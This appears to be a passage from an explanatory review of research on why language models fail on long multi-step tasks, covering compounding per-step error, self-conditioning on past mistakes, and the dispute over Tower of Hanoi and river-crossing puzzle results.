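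If a model gets each step right with a constant probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, its chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. The number of steps at which this chance falls to one half is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If errors are independent, a model that is 99% accurate per step has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and one that is 99.9% accurate has about the same chance of completing 693. Small gains in per-step accuracy can therefore greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish.

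Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, both released in 2025, without letting them write out their working. Most were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns. If its accuracy had been constant, it would have got at most about 95.5% of steps right, well below its accuracy at the start.

Its accuracy must therefore have fallen along the way. Two possible reasons are that the record of the conversation gets longer and that it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these, the researchers rewrote the record so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. They judged each new step by whether the model added the right number to its previous total, so an old mistake didn't automatically make the next step wrong. With a correct record, the smaller models were somewhat less accurate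 at turn 100 than at the start. Their accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more mistakes.

Larger models performed better with long records, but they remained sensitive to past mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity arises because models learn to produce a likely continuation of the preceding text, and a series of errors is likely to continue with another error. The same tendency might explain why Gemma2 2B kept repeating its most frequent action.

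Qwen3 models that wrote out long reasoning before each answer didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Showing a model only its most recent turns also helped, but this works only in tasks where the model doesn't need the earlier ones. Telling models to check their earlier answers had mixed results, partly because they made new mistakes while checking.

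The researchers also measured how many additions a model could complete in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without writing out their working, even large models managed no more than about six. The table shows results for models that could reason at length. The last column is calculated assuming a constant error rate.

| Model, as tested in 2025 | Additions completed | Implied error rate |
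|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The task is artificial, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. They also examined published records of failures on three more realistic tests for AI agents. They estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled the effect of past mistakes, though they had to judge this from descriptions of each failure.

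### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

A few months earlier, in *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) had drawn a more pessimistic conclusion from a similar kind of failure. One of their puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. A player can always solve the puzzle by moving all but the largest disk to the spare peg, moving the largest disk to its destination, and then moving the others on top of it, using the same method for each smaller stack.

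Shojaee and colleagues mainly tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, both released in early 2025, and analysed 25 attempts per model at each level of difficulty. Accuracy fell to almost zero once a puzzle was large enough. Near that point, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had most of their token allowance left. The researchers then included the solution algorithm in the instructions, so that the models only had to execute it, but the models still failed at roughly the same number of disks.

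This is strong evidence that finding the method wasn't the obstacle. It doesn't follow that the models reason worse about larger puzzles, because a constant error rate would also produce a sudden collapse. Suppose a model gets one move in 1,000 wrong:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

A constant rate can't easily explain all the results, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve. It also solved the five-disk tower almost every time, yet failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large versions of the river puzzle are rare in the training data. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) attributes such differences to how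 quickly a puzzle's solution lengthens, how many actions are available, and how local the effects of each move are.

The sharpest criticism came from Lawsen (2025), who pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible puzzles. In the river puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat, and some combinations of people can't be left together. Shojaee and colleagues kept the boat's capacity at three for the larger puzzles, but no solution exists for six or more pairs with a boat that size.

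Lawsen also argued that models cut their answers short because complete lists of moves are so long. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, were highly accurate. But he ran only a few trials, and a model that can state the method in a program may still fail to execute all 32,767 moves itself.

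The limit on output explains less than Lawsen first thought. A move takes about ten tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), so a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks, and he acknowledges that most models failed before nine disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports that a 30,000-token limit cut off no answers in its Tower of Hanoi tests, and concludes that the limit wasn't the main constraint.

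Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both criticisms on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten attempts at each setting. They asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

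On the river puzzle, by contrast, once the researchers used only solvable versions, the model reliably moved 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which takes about 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. So Lawsen was right about the river puzzle, but long answers explain at most part of the failure on the Tower of Hanoi. These scores all come from models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may fail at very different lengths.

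### Telling a shortcut from a slip

An agent that is saving effort should think for longer if mistakes are penalised more heavily, and for less time if thinking is. A fault in execution need not respond to either change. Lieder and colleagues' design is useful because it tests for these responses. Without such a test, almost any early stop can look optimal, because a researcher can assume whatever penalty for thinking would justify it. In the earlier anchoring example, someone who made only one adjustment would be acting optimally if each adjustment carried a penalty of between 25 and 50 points.

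Other designs distinguish other causes.

| What the researchers changed | Study | What this helps to separate |
|---|---|---|
| The cost of time and of errors | Lieder and colleagues | Saving effort from a fixed bias |
| How much a habit costs | Huys and colleagues | A fresh calculation from a reflex |
| Whether the agent has to find the method | Shojaee and colleagues, Sinha and colleagues | Poor planning from poor execution |
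| The mistakes in the agent's record | Sinha and colleagues | The effect of length from the effect of earlier errors |

By these tests, saving effort is the best fit for the anchoring results and for most of the planning results from Callaway and colleagues. Pruning at large losses also saves effort, but people don't seem to decide each time whether the saving is worthwhile. The running totals show the clearest failures of execution, because there was nothing to plan and no useful step to skip.

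Failures on the Tower of Hanoi are harder to classify. A model that writes less reasoning as the puzzle grows might be saving effort, as Lawsen's example of a shortened answer suggests. But Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed when asked for only a few moves at a time, which leaves little reason to save effort and so suggests a failure of execution. The puzzle experiments didn't vary the penalty for a mistake. A direct test would reward accuracy more highly on some puzzles than on others and measure whether the model's effort and error rate changed.

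Repeating a task can also help show whether a model's errors are random. If the errors were independent and the model made one 10% of the time, the majority answer from three attempts would be wrong less than 3% of the time. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting improved Gemma3 12B's results only marginally. Longer written reasoning helped much more than repeated short answers, so at least some of the model's errors probably came from a consistent weakness in how it did the task rather than from random slips.
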